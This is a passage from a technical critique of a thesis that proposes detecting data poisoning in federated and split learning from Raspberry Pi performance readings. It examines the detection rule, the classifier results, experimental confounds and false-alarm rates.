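where the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The algorithm flags a device when its DCPI is greater than the threshold.

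According to Kuchida, a high DCPI suggests a significant departure from clean operation, but the formula compares the observed CPI with the threshold, not with the clean CPI. The threshold is the difference between two baselines and can be far from either.

The thesis does not simplify the rule, but its formulas can be reduced to a single condition. For the DCPI to exceed the threshold, the observed CPI must be either more than twice the threshold or less than zero. A CPI cannot be negative, so the algorithm flags a device only when

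CPI_observed > 2 × |CPI_idle − CPI_clean|

The following invented baselines show what this means for a device whose data are still clean and whose CPI has not changed since the baseline:

| Idle CPI | Clean CPI | Threshold | Flagged above | Does the rule flag the clean device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
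| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No |

With an idle CPI of 0.01, the rule is reasonable because the algorithm flags the device only if its CPI rises from the clean baseline of 0.05 to above 0.08. With an idle CPI of 0.03, the limit drops to 0.04, so the algorithm flags the device even if its CPI stays at 0.05. When training produces more change points than idling, this false alarm occurs whenever the clean CPI is less than twice the idle CPI.

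The last row shows the opposite problem. A device might have fewer change points during training than when idle, because training keeps the processor steadily busy while an idle device responds to occasional background tasks. In this example, the algorithm would not flag the device even if its CPI rose to eight times its clean value.

The rule also never flags a device for having too few change points. With the baselines in the first row, a CPI of 0.03 gives the same DCPI as the clean value of 0.05, and a completely steady record gives a DCPI of 0.04, which equals but does not exceed the threshold. If poisoning made a device's readings steadier, or lengthened its rounds without adding shifts, the detector would miss it.

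Kuchida subtracts one baseline from the other to cancel the effect of other software on the device. This removes the background activity from the threshold, but not from the reading that the algorithm compares with it. If background programs add 0.04 to both baselines in the first row, the baselines become 0.05 and 0.09, and the threshold stays at 0.04. But the same programs also add 0.04 to the observed CPI, which rises to 0.09 on clean data. That is above the limit of 0.08, so the algorithm flags the device.

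A more direct rule would compare the observed CPI with the clean CPI and allow for normal variation between rounds. If the ten clean rounds had an average CPI of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, an operator might flag anything above 0.08 or below 0.02, which is more than three standard deviations from the average. This rule would need no idle baseline, and it would catch unusually steady readings as well as unusually erratic ones. The operator would still have to be sure that the data were clean during those ten rounds.

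### The second stage

Kuchida also trained classifiers to label devices as poisoned or clean. They use up to four inputs:

- the device's DCPI
- the device's CPI
- the shared model's accuracy on validation data
- the shared model's loss

Each example was one device in one round, labeled by whether Kuchida had poisoned that device. Kuchida used 80 percent of the examples for training and the rest for testing, with separate classifiers for federated and split learning. The threshold rule needs only idle and clean baselines, but a classifier also needs examples of poisoned training. An operator would have to poison some devices to get them.

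One of the two methods, a random forest, consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the DCPI is above 0.03. It learns these tests from a different random sample of the training examples. The forest outputs the most common answer among its trees. The other method, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training examples whose inputs are most similar to the new case and outputs their most common label.

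A classifier can avoid some of the threshold rule's mistakes because it learns from the examples which scores are suspicious. For instance, it could learn that a DCPI slightly above the threshold is normal. But the DCPI contains little information beyond the CPI. If every device had the same threshold, the CPI alone would determine the DCPI, so adding the DCPI would give the classifier no new information. If the thresholds differ, the two numbers together also contain some information about the device's baselines.

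Accuracy and loss describe the shared model, so they are the same for all ten devices in a round, but they can help a classifier estimate how many devices are poisoned. If accuracy fell to 40 percent only in runs where all ten devices held poisoned data, a classifier could label every device in such a round correctly without using the devices' own readings. In federated learning, the random forest's accuracy rose from 77 percent with the DCPI alone to 87 percent with all four inputs, and some of that gain could come from estimating the number of poisoned devices in this way.

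The nearest-neighbour method is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs, because it measures similarity by distance. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, two rounds can easily differ by 0.1 in accuracy but by only 0.01 in DCPI, in which case accuracy contributes 100 times as much as DCPI to the squared distance. Rescaling the inputs would correct this, but Kuchida does not say whether the experiments used rescaled inputs. The random forest does not have this problem, because each question in a tree concerns one input at a time.

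### After a device is flagged

In the published algorithm, the classifier runs only on devices that the threshold rule has flagged, and it calculates the "amount of poisoning". In the experiments, however, the classifiers received rounds from all devices, flagged or not, and returned a yes-or-no result. The experiments therefore do not show how well the two stages would work in sequence.

The algorithm also takes no action against a flagged device. After the checks, the server computes the usual weighted average of the updates from all devices, including flagged ones. If ten devices hold equal shares of the data, a device correctly flagged as poisoned still contributes a tenth of the new model.

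To protect the model, the server would have to leave flagged devices out of the average:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n_kept) · w_k, over the devices that were not flagged

Here n_kept is the number of examples on the remaining devices. In the example with ten equal devices, removing one would raise each remaining device's weight from a tenth to a ninth. A false alarm would remove a clean device's data from that round of training.

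## What the Raspberry Pi experiments found

In Kuchida's experiments, the DCPI tended to rise with the poisoning ratio. A random forest using only the DCPI correctly labelled 77 percent of cases (each case being one device in one round) in federated learning and 81 percent in split learning. However, several features of the experiments could have produced similar figures even if corrupted data had no effect on the hardware.

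### The test bench

Kuchida set up ten Raspberry Pi 4s in a temperature-controlled room and connected them by cable to a laptop that acted as the server. Kuchida ran the training on Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, after adapting it for split learning. TrashNet has about 2,500 photographs, so each device held around 250, and a poisoning ratio of 5 percent meant corrupting about a dozen of those 250.

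The four corruptions, six poisoning ratios and four numbers of poisoned devices make 96 combinations for each kind of training.

The number of times each combination ran is less clear. An editing note left in the thesis lists three trials for federated learning and for clean split learning, but only one for split learning on poisoned data. The results are consistent with this, since Kuchida reports a spread for every federated accuracy but only for the clean one in split learning. Those trial counts would make 390 training sessions, whereas Kuchida counts 200. The size of the classifiers' dataset fits 390 better. It had about 160,000 samples, one per device per round, which is 16,000 rounds. That would average 80 rounds per session over 200 sessions or 41 over 390, and clean training typically converged within 40.

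It matters that each setup was tested only once, because split learning gave erratic results. With blurred pictures on four devices, accuracy was 31.6 percent at a poisoning ratio of 25 percent but 43.3 percent at a ratio of 30 percent. With hidden text in 5 percent of one device's pictures, accuracy was 56.9 percent, higher than on clean data.

### Accuracy followed the number of devices

On clean data, the federated model classified 73.6 percent of the test pictures correctly and the split model 53.7 percent. Split learning with a single device reached 71.8 percent, so the problem lay in combining several devices. Kuchida attributes it to communication delays and the way the model was divided. Another possible cause is that the devices' copies of the first three layers came to differ, since in Kuchida's description each device updates its own copy and no step averages them. The server's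 layers may therefore have had to process ten different kinds of activation.

Poisoning lowered accuracy in both kinds of training. Averaging Kuchida's results over the four corruptions and six ratios gives the following figures:

| Poisoned devices | Federated accuracy | Split accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 44.1% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 38.8% |

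The poisoning ratio affected accuracy far less than the number of devices did. Averaged over the corruptions and numbers of devices, federated accuracy was 60.2 percent at a ratio of 5 percent and 56.9 percent at a ratio of 30 percent. In Kuchida's statistical tests for federated learning, the effect size was 0.66 for the number of devices and 0.22 for the ratio, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that every comparison gives the same ranking.

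This is strange, because six times as many corrupted pictures should do much more damage. The results for blurring show the problem most clearly:

| Devices with blurred pictures | Ratio on each device | Share of all pictures blurred | Federated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 70.5% |
| 7 | 5% | 3.5% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 46.3% |
| 4 | 15% | 6% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 62.5% |

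Blurring 5 percent of the pictures on all ten devices lowered accuracy by 27 points. Blurring more than twice as many pictures, but on only four devices, lowered it by 11 points, so the amount of blurred data cannot explain the difference.

Corrupted test pictures cannot explain the drop in accuracy either. In Flower, each device tests the model on its own pictures that it did not use for training. If Kuchida's program had also blurred 5 percent of those, and the model had misclassified them all, the measured accuracy would have fallen by at most 5 points.

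Occlusion raises the same doubt. Kuchida used a standard function, RandomErasing, with its usual range of rectangle sizes. Programmers normally apply this function to training pictures to teach a model to handle partly hidden objects. On Kuchida's test bench, applying it to one picture in 20 on every device reduced accuracy to 49.4 percent.

Hidden text is the hardest case to explain. When it was used on all ten devices, accuracy was only 49 to 52 percent, and it was practically the same at a ratio of 5 percent (51.5) as at 30 percent (51.2). Yet a 50-character message takes only 400 bits, which fit into 134 pixels, while a TrashNet photograph has almost 200,000. The program probably also shrank the photographs before training, which would remove most of the changes by blending neighbouring pixels. With the usual pooling layers, which halve the height and width of the picture, a network for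 full-size photographs would need about 6 million weights, and Kuchida's had about 2 million.

Most likely, a poisoned device differed from a clean one in some way that did not depend on how many pictures were corrupt. For example, the poisoning program might have resized or re-saved the device's whole collection, or lost some of the pictures. The training program might have scaled the pixel values differently when it loaded them. The thesis does not contain enough detail to choose between these possibilities. Any of them could also have changed the device's readings, since larger files take longer to load and a smaller collection shortens each round.

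Label flipping is a partial exception. With all ten devices poisoned, accuracy fell from 50.3 percent to 36.6 percent as the poisoning ratio rose from 5 to 30 percent. The harm therefore grew with the number of wrong labels, on top of the unexplained loss already present at the lowest ratio.

### Changes in the gradients

Kuchida also compared the gradients from clean and poisoned training using the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between them. This error rose with the level of poisoning in every layer. Its correlation with the poisoning level was 0.85 or 0.86 in the three image-processing layers and 0.95 or 0.96 in the three classification layers. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

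Kuchida concludes that poisoned inputs cause noisy or conflicting updates, which hinder learning. That may be right, but it explains little about the hardware's performance, because computing a noisy gradient takes the same number of operations as computing a clean one. Two clean runs with different random starting weights would also produce different gradients. Comparing such runs would show how much of the measured error was due to poisoning.

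### The scores rose with the poisoning ratio

For each federated session, Kuchida calculated the DCPI separately for the poisoned and the clean devices. The clean ones served as the reference for a ratio of 0 percent. The table compares the correlation between the ratio and the DCPI with the damage that each corruption did to the model:

| Corruption | Correlation of ratio and DCPI | Federated accuracy, all devices at 30% |
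|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.92 | 51.2% |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 46.1% |
| Blurring | 0.84 | 41.4% |
| Label flipping | 0.76 | 36.6% |

The DCPI followed the ratio most closely for the corruption that harmed the model least, and least closely for the one that harmed it most. If disrupted learning caused the change in the readings, the order should be roughly the reverse. Differences between the image files fit these results better, because hiding text in an image requires a lossless file format, while flipping labels doesn't change the images.

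However, the files cannot account for the correlation of 0.76 with label flipping. Part of it could come from using different devices as the reference. If the poisoned devices had a higher DCPI than the clean ones by the same amount at every ratio, the seven averages, one for each level from 0 to 30 percent, would still have a correlation of 0.61 with the ratio. Any fixed difference between the two groups would have this effect, whatever its cause. The correlations are all higher than 0.61, so there may also be a real trend, but seven averages are too few to rule out chance.

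A fixed difference is plausible because no two boards run exactly alike. Studying spectrum sensors, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues found that normal behaviour varied from one Raspberry Pi to another, and they suggest that network traffic, temperature or other processes might be responsible. Comparing devices within a session helps because they share the same room, model and time. But Kuchida would also have had to compare each device running on clean data with the same device running on poisoned data to separate the effect of poisoning from differences between boards.

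In split learning, Kuchida compared the poisoned and clean scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which counts how many of all possible poisoned–clean pairs have a higher clean score. The count, U, was 0, so every poisoned score in the test was above every clean one.

That result cannot describe individual devices in individual rounds, because a single cut-off would then label every case correctly, and the random forest was right only 81 percent of the time. The test presumably compared averages over many rounds. Averages can separate cleanly even when the individual scores overlap a great deal, and an operator judging a device during training sees only the individual scores.

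### A trial without higher scores

Kuchida examined one trial device by device but did not state whether it used federated or split learning. On seven of the ten devices, 30 percent of the pictures were blurred, which should have made the poisoning easy to detect. Over 20 rounds, the average DCPI of the poisoned devices was no higher than that of the clean ones.

Kuchida points instead to their greater variability. The variance of the DCPI was 0.0000455 among poisoned devices and 0.0000397 among clean ones. In terms of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, that is a difference of 7 percent. With 20 rounds from each device, there would be 140 poisoned scores and 60 clean ones. If the two groups were in fact equally variable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. (This assumes independent scores with a bell-shaped distribution. Successive rounds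 on one device are probably similar, which would make chance differences more common still.)

Kuchida reports a significant Mann–Whitney result for this trial too, with U = 12,532. But U cannot exceed the number of pairs of poisoned and clean scores, and 140 poisoned and 60 clean scores make only 8,400 pairs. A U of 12,532 would require at least 25 scores from each device, so the test must have used more rounds than Kuchida states or a unit other than one score per device per round.

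The test also compares how high the scores are and is not designed to detect a difference in how much they vary. If it did find a real difference, the poisoned devices may have scored lower than the clean ones. The threshold rule would not have caught that difference, because it flags only high scores.

The trial suggests that monitoring does not reliably identify abnormal devices, although Kuchida takes it as a sign that it does. An operator has to pick out the poisoned devices within a single training session, and in this trial even the averages over 20 rounds did not distinguish them.

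### What the classifiers may have learned

The classifiers provide Kuchida's main evidence on individual devices. The table shows how often they were right on the test samples:

| Inputs | Random forest, federated | Random forest, split | Nearest neighbours, federated | Nearest neighbours, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPI | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| DCPI, accuracy | 77% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| DCPI, CPI | 77% | 81% | 75% | 77% |
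| DCPI, CPI, accuracy | 83% | 76% | 76% | 71% |
| DCPI, CPI, accuracy, loss | 87% | 78% | 73% | 65% |

The sessions with one, four, seven and ten poisoned devices together contain 22 poisoned devices out of 40. If every session contributed the same number of samples, a classifier that labeled every sample "poisoned" would be right 55 percent of the time. All the results in the table are better than this baseline.

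A classifier could also do well by inferring only how many devices were poisoned in a session. If it labeled every device clean when the number was one or four, and poisoned when it was seven or ten, it would be right 90, 60, 70 and 100 percent of the time, or 80 percent overall, without having learned anything about a particular device. It could infer the number from the federated model's accuracy, which was around 71, 65, 53 or 46 percent depending on how many devices were poisoned. When the classifier's inputs include accuracy and loss, its 87 percent should therefore be compared with 80 percent.

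In split learning, by contrast, adding the model's accuracy to the DCPI reduced the random forest's result from 81 to 72 percent. Accuracy was a poorer guide there to the number of poisoned devices because the single trials varied so much, and it may have only added noise to the classifier's input.

The identity of the device could be another clue. In the one example Kuchida gives, devices 1 to 7 are poisoned and devices 8 to 10 are clean. If Kuchida always began with device 1, some devices were poisoned much more often than others:

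| Devices | Sessions in which they are poisoned | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Poisoned | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | Three in four | Poisoned | 75% |
| 5 to 7 | Half | Either | 50% |
| 8 to 10 | One in four | Clean | 75% |

A classifier that used only the device's identity would then be right 70 percent of the time. Given the number of poisoned devices as well, it would always be right, because the poisoned devices always come first in the list.

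Performance readings can carry this kind of information. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) describes a system for telling individual Raspberry Pis apart, using 100 days of processor, graphics, memory and storage measurements from 45 boards. The differences between boards are small, so the measurements had to be very precise. The researchers fixed the chips' clock speeds and ran the measuring program on a processor core reserved for it. Kuchida's ordinary monitoring data would reveal less about the hardware, but the DCPI already contains a threshold calculated from idle and clean baselines, and that threshold may differ between devices.

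The classifiers' results are compatible with such a shortcut but do not establish it. In federated learning, adding the CPI to the DCPI did not improve the random forest. When the model's accuracy was also an input, adding the CPI raised the result from 77 to 83 percent. That could happen if the CPI helped to identify the device and the accuracy indicated how many devices were poisoned, or if both inputs contained real information about poisoning.

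Kuchida's split of the samples, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, adds to the uncertainty. Scikit-learn, the Python library Kuchida used, shuffles samples by default before dividing them. If a device contributed 40 rounds to a session, about 32 would land in the training set and eight in the test set. The test rounds would then closely resemble labeled rounds in the training set, and the classifier could succeed by memorizing that device's readings from that session.

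Kuchida could check whether the detector works on new cases by testing the classifier on whole sessions left out of training. Leaving out all the samples from one device, and repeating this for each of the ten, would show whether it works on a board that was not in its training data. Both checks need only the existing data. Separate results for each corruption and ratio would also help, as would the share of mistakes that were false alarms. Kuchida gives only the overall accuracy for the classifiers and no success rate for the threshold rule.

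### Extra load and a second dataset

Kuchida then tested whether other programs would interfere with the detector. On some devices, the tool stress-ng ran 4, 8 or 12 background processes during federated training, each using about 10 percent of a processor core. A Raspberry Pi 4 has four cores, so 12 processes used about 30 percent of its capacity. Training used about 70 percent, so together they almost fully occupied the processor.

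The idle and clean CPIs stayed stable, and the poisoned devices still had higher scores. The U statistic was 4 with 4 processes, 0 with 8, and 4 with 12. If these tests also compared averages, these low values mean that nearly all the poisoned devices' averages were higher than the clean devices' averages.

The test was fairly gentle because a constant extra load raises the level of the processor readings, while the DCPI depends on how often that level shifts. Programs that start and stop during training would interfere more. Kuchida acknowledges that background activity on a device with many uses, such as a smartphone, can look like poisoning, and expects the detector to work best on devices that do a single job. The thesis suggests learning each device's typical usage first or comparing several devices. It also notes that failing hardware can distort the readings and that sharing them can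 reveal what a device's owner is doing.

For a second dataset, Kuchida returned to the Chinese traffic signs of the feasibility study, this time with split learning. The devices fine-tuned MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network that had already learned from other pictures. Kuchida again found higher DCPIs at higher poisoning ratios, and a Mann–Whitney test again gave U = 0. Three classifiers produced these results:

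| Inputs | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPI | 81% | 78% | 52% |
| DCPI, CPI | 82% | 79% | 60% |
| DCPI, accuracy | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| DCPI, CPI, accuracy, loss | 79% | 70% | 68% |

The first two classifiers did about as well as they had on the waste pictures, even though the network and the pictures were new. Kuchida reports averages of 80 percent with the DCPI alone and 81 percent with the CPI added. Including the support vector machine lowers these averages to 70 and 74 percent.

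A support vector machine separates two groups with a boundary, which for a single input is usually one or a few cut-off values. If a high DCPI reliably meant poisoned data, training should have produced a cut-off that worked, but the classifier was 52 percent accurate. If 55 percent of the samples were poisoned, labeling every sample "poisoned" would have been more accurate.

The other two methods can learn much finer distinctions. A random forest, for example, can divide the scores into many narrow ranges and give each its own label. Suppose one change point in 20 readings gives two devices the same CPI of 0.05, and their thresholds are 0.011 and 0.013. Their DCPIs are then 0.039 and 0.037. A forest could learn that 0.037 belongs to the second device, which was usually clean. This would give many correct answers on these ten boards but would not help with an eleventh.

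Badly chosen settings can also make a support vector machine fail, and Kuchida does not list its settings. Still, the 29-point gap is a reason to doubt that the classifiers were only detecting a higher score.

### Separating poisoning from processing

One more experiment could show whether the device readings respond to corrupted data or to the way the poisoning program handled the files. It needs three versions of each device's collection:

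- **Untouched:** the original pictures.
- **Processed:** pictures that have gone through the whole poisoning program, with the corruption itself switched off.
- **Poisoned:** pictures that have gone through the same program with the corruption switched on.

The program must switch off the corruption but do everything else as before. For blurring, it would use a radius of zero. For occlusion, it would paint the original pixels back over themselves. For hidden text, it would write back the binary digits already there and save the file in the same lossless format. For label flipping, it would replace each chosen label with the same one. The program should choose the same pictures in the processed and poisoned versions and store them in the same way, and the devices should load them with the same code.

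| Average DCPI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Poisoned higher than processed, processed equal to untouched | The corruption changes how the device runs |
| Poisoned equal to processed, both higher than untouched | The file handling does |
| Processed between the other two | Both contribute |

Every device should train on all three versions in different sessions, in random order, so that differences between boards and any warming over the day would cancel out. The comparison should use one average per device and session, because counting every round as separate evidence would make the results look far more certain than they are.

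The same experiment would help to explain the losses in accuracy. If all ten devices trained on processed but uncorrupted pictures, the federated model should again reach about 73.6 percent accuracy. If it reached only about 50 percent, the file handling would have caused most of the loss that Kuchida attributes to poisoning.

### No replication so far

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published version of the detector and no independent replication. Kuchida notes that a 2025 workshop at INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, accepted part of the thesis, but does not say which part. It may well have been the other half, which is about using language models to choose and set up devices, because the workshop was about combining edge computing with large models.

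The closest independent hardware study is *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, by Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024). They also ran Flower on Raspberry Pis, along with Nvidia Jetson boards, and trained a system to detect network intrusions. They aimed to measure how well federated learning withstands poisoning, not whether device readings reveal it. Kuchida, Salazar and colleagues have since worked on other problems in federated learning, using small language models to adjust training when the devices' models drift apart or the data on the devices change.

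## False alarms from ordinary causes

Kuchida's Raspberry Pis ran in a room at about 23°C and gave training priority over everything else. In other settings, a device's readings change for many reasons unrelated to its training data, so a detector that looks for unusual readings will also flag clean devices. Because clean devices normally far outnumber poisoned ones, even a moderate error rate can make most alarms false.

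### What else changes the readings

Other programs use the same processor, memory and storage as training. In Kuchida's test, a constant background load barely affected the detector, but real programs start and stop. If a phone backs up photos during training, the processor load may shift when the backup begins and again when it ends, which adds two change points to the record.

A chip's temperature depends on its surroundings as well as its workload. A camera in direct sunlight starts warmer than one in the shade, and dust on a heat sink slows cooling. A chip that gets too hot lowers its speed, cools, speeds up and heats again. Each switch in speed can produce a change point, so an overheating device may look suspicious while it trains on good data.

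Many phones slow their processors when the battery runs low and return to full speed when plugged in. Some also slow down as the battery ages, because an old battery cannot supply short bursts of high power. Training only on phones that are charging avoids part of this problem, although charging also warms the phone, which can slow it too. The memory cards in many Raspberry Pis wear out with repeated writing and may slow down before they fail, so the device takes longer to load each picture.

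Network delays matter more in split learning than in federated learning. A federated device communicates between stretches of training, and Kuchida removed those waits from the record. But a split-learning device has to wait for the server's gradient after every batch, so a slow connection causes pauses in the middle of training, and the processor load drops and recovers each time.

Unpoisoned data can also be unusual. Fog removes detail from a photograph much as blurring does, which makes the compressed file smaller. Pictures taken in the dark are often grainy, which makes them harder to compress. A new camera might double the resolution. If Kuchida's detector responded to the picture files rather than to the corruption, as some of the results suggest, a change in the weather could trigger a false alarm.

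### Differences between hardware models

Readings depend heavily on the hardware, even when the software and task are the same. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) timed a short function that generates a random number on 55 Raspberry Pis of four models. They summarised every 1,000 runs with 13 statistics, such as the minimum, average and standard deviation, and collected 50,000 of these summaries from each board.

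A small neural network then identified the model of the board from a single summary, with only 15 errors in about 550,000 test samples. The researchers expected a good result because the four models have different processors. They left distinguishing individual boards of the same model to later work.

A single normal range for all devices would work badly in a mixed fleet. If 50 of the devices were Raspberry Pi 4s and five were Pi 1s, a range set for the Pi 4s could falsely flag all five Pi 1s in every round. A range wide enough for both boards could hide a real change in either. Replacing a broken Pi 3 with a Pi 4 would also make the old device's baseline useless, even if the new device trained on the same pictures.

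### Baselines shift without an attack

A baseline can also go out of date on a device that nobody has replaced. Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues (2020), in *In Datacenter Performance, The Only Constant Is Change*, studied CloudLab, a testbed that lends whole machines to researchers. They ran the same processor, memory and disk tests on more than 1,600 machines from May 2017 to February 2020 and collected about 6.9 million measurements.

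They found between 583 and 2,439 change points, depending on how sensitive they made the detection. At a middle setting, there were about four change points for every ten series of processor measurements, nine for disk and twelve for memory. Unlike the squared error that Kuchida used, their cost function limits how much any one measurement can add, so a few extreme values do not create a change point.

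Duplyakin and colleagues traced several of the changes to routine maintenance:

| Maintenance | Machines | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three changes to the firmware settings | An HPE server | Processor tests took 3.1% less time, and memory bandwidth rose 6.0% |
| Operating system upgrade | A Dell server | Memory bandwidth fell 2.7% |
| The same upgrade | Another HPE server | Memory bandwidth fell 0.8% |
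| Kernel update | The same Dell server | Processor tests took 1.4% longer, and memory bandwidth fell 1.7% |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and this update included security fixes that slowed the machines somewhat. A new compiler was introduced at the same time. To find out which had caused the slowdown, the researchers ran the tests on a machine with the new compiler and the old kernel, and concluded that it was the kernel.

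These shifts occurred between days, whereas Kuchida counted change points within a round. A device that becomes permanently slower does not necessarily have more of them. But the shifts would cause false alarms in a detector that compares running times with a baseline. For example, a clean round might take 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and the operator might flag anything above 101.2 seconds. If a kernel update makes each round 1.4 percent longer, the average rises to 101.4 seconds, and the detector flags about 70 percent of clean rounds from then on.

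The operator cannot correct all the baselines by the same amount, because the operating system upgrade affected some machines several times as much as others. The safe course is to record each baseline again after every significant update.

### Faults that look like attacks

Performance readings can show that a device is behaving unusually, but not why. If someone smears a camera lens on purpose, the device trains on the same pictures as it would if rain had blurred the lens, so processor readings cannot distinguish the two cases.

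Hardware faults are hard to tell apart as well. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, examined seven months of faults in the clusters where ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, trains large models. Unusual processor readings accompanied 80 percent of memory errors, 83 percent of failures in the links between graphics processors, and 62 percent of errors in the software that runs on those processors. An engineer could not have told from those readings alone which of these had happened.

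How much the cause matters depends on what the operator wants to do:

| Cause | Does it harm the model? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody corrupts the data | Yes | Exclude the device and investigate |
| The lens is dirty | Yes | Exclude the device until somebody cleans it |
| The storage is failing | Possibly | Check the data and repair the device |
| A backup is running, or the day is hot | No | Keep the device |

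An operator who only wants to protect the current model doesn't need to distinguish sabotage from a dirty lens, because either is a reason to leave the device out of training. The difference matters afterwards, because cleaning the lens solves the problem, while an attacker may come back or may already have reached other devices. It also matters if the operator is going to accuse somebody, such as a participating hospital.

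An operator who mistakes a harmless cause for poisoning and excludes a clean device immediately loses that device's training data. The excluded devices are also unlikely to be a random sample. Those with the most unusual readings may be the oldest phones or the only cameras that work at night. Excluding them would make the model worse for the people and conditions that already had the fewest examples.

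### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that 1,000 devices take part in training and ten of them hold poisoned data. Suppose also that the detector classifies 81 percent of the poisoned devices and 81 percent of the clean ones correctly. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Clean | 188.1 | 801.9 | 990 |
| Total | 196.2 | 803.8 | 1,000 |

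About 8 of the 196 flagged devices are poisoned, so the precision is about 4 percent. An operator who expelled every flagged device would lose 188 clean ones.

The figure of 81 percent comes from Kuchida's random forest in split learning, but there it is the accuracy. Kuchida reports neither the true-positive rate nor the true-negative rate (the share of clean devices that the detector leaves unflagged). Different pairs of rates could produce the same accuracy. If 55 percent of the test samples were poisoned, as they would be if every session contributed equally, all of these are possible:

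| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy in the test | Precision with 10 poisoned devices in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.6% | 81% | 11% |
| 81% | 19% | 81% | 4% |
| 90% | 30% | 81% | 3% |

The alarms would still help an operator decide which devices to check first. Checking the 196 flagged devices would find about eight of the ten poisoned ones, with a fifth of the work of checking all 1,000. This could be worthwhile if each check is as simple as wiping a lens, but the alarms would not justify expelling devices automatically.

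For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more clean devices than poisoned ones. With the same true-positive rate, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

0.81 × 10 / 990 ≈ 0.8 percent

which is less than a twentieth of the 19 percent assumed above.

False alarms also add up if the detector runs in every round. If the rounds are independent, a clean device has a 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5 percent, chance of getting through 20 rounds without an alarm. The detector would therefore flag about 975 of the 990 clean devices at least once.

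### Waiting for more than one alarm

An operator can reduce the number of false alarms by acting only after several. With the same assumptions, three possible rules would give the following results over 20 rounds:

| The operator acts after | Clean devices affected | Poisoned devices caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 975 | 10 | 1% |
| Three alarms in a row | 97 | 10 | 9% |
| Ten alarms in 20 rounds | 1.7 | 10 | 85% |

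The last rule looks excellent only because the calculation assumes that each round is an independent test. Many ordinary causes persist across rounds: a camera in the sun may be too hot all afternoon, and a worn memory card is slow in every round. In the extreme case, the detector would flag the same 188 clean devices and the same eight poisoned ones every time, and precision would stay at 4 percent however long the operator waited.

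Kuchida's device-by-device trial suggests repetition may not help much, because the poisoned devices scored no higher on average than the clean ones. If the poisoned devices had been a little more likely to score high in each round, the averages should have shown it.

Waiting also gives the poisoned data time to do harm. A device cannot reach ten alarms before the tenth round, and Kuchida's most heavily poisoned federated runs ended around round 7. Even if the server waited for only three alarms in a row, it would have averaged in two poisoned updates before it could act. A device whose data are corrupted only now and then, such as a camera that mists over in the mornings, might never reach three in a row.

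### Stricter thresholds and individual baselines

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms immediately, but the detector then misses more poisoned devices. How many depends on how far the scores of the two groups overlap. If both groups' scores follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, the averages have to be about 1.76 standard deviations apart for the detector to classify 81 percent of each group correctly. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

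| False-positive rate | Clean devices flagged | Poisoned devices flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 188 | 8.1 | 4% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 48% |

With the strictest threshold, the detector misses nine of the ten poisoned devices, and about half of its alarms are still false. The scores of poisoned and unpoisoned devices overlap too much for a better threshold to fix this, so the detector needs a score that separates the two groups more clearly.

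Recording a separate baseline for each device accounts for lasting differences between boards, including those between board models. Kuchida's clean baseline took ten rounds to record, typically at least a quarter as long as training the model. The operator would have to repeat this after updates and repairs, each time with data known to be clean. If the data are already corrupt, the detector will treat the effects of the corruption as normal, as happened with the vibration detector that Ino and colleagues attacked with sound.

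### Comparing devices with one another

Comparing devices with each other in the same round doesn't require a clean record from the past. If a hot day or an update affects all devices equally, none stands out. Deng and colleagues built Minder on this principle. A training job in ByteDance's clusters averaged about two faults a day, and engineers typically needed more than half an hour to find the machine responsible.

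Minder examines one metric at a time, starting with those that have proved most sensitive to faults:

1. It divides each machine's readings, taken once a second, into short overlapping windows.
2. A small neural network, trained on that metric alone, compresses each window into a few numbers and so filters out noise.
3. Minder measures how far each machine's numbers are from those of every other machine and adds up the distances. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if the total is far enough above the rest.
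4. Minder moves on to the next window and repeats the comparison. It raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes.
5. If no machine does, Minder goes on to the next metric.

The four-minute rule works because most faults in the clusters disturbed the readings for longer than that, while random fluctuations passed quickly. Without the rule, Minder raised more false alarms.

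In a test on 150 faults that engineers had confirmed, Minder had a precision of 90.4 percent and a recall (true-positive rate) of 88.3 percent. A standard statistical method for finding outliers had a precision of 78.8 percent and a recall of 76.7 percent. Deng and colleagues do not report how much fault-free operation the test included. Precision would be lower in clusters where faults are rarer, for the same reason as in the example with 1,000 devices.

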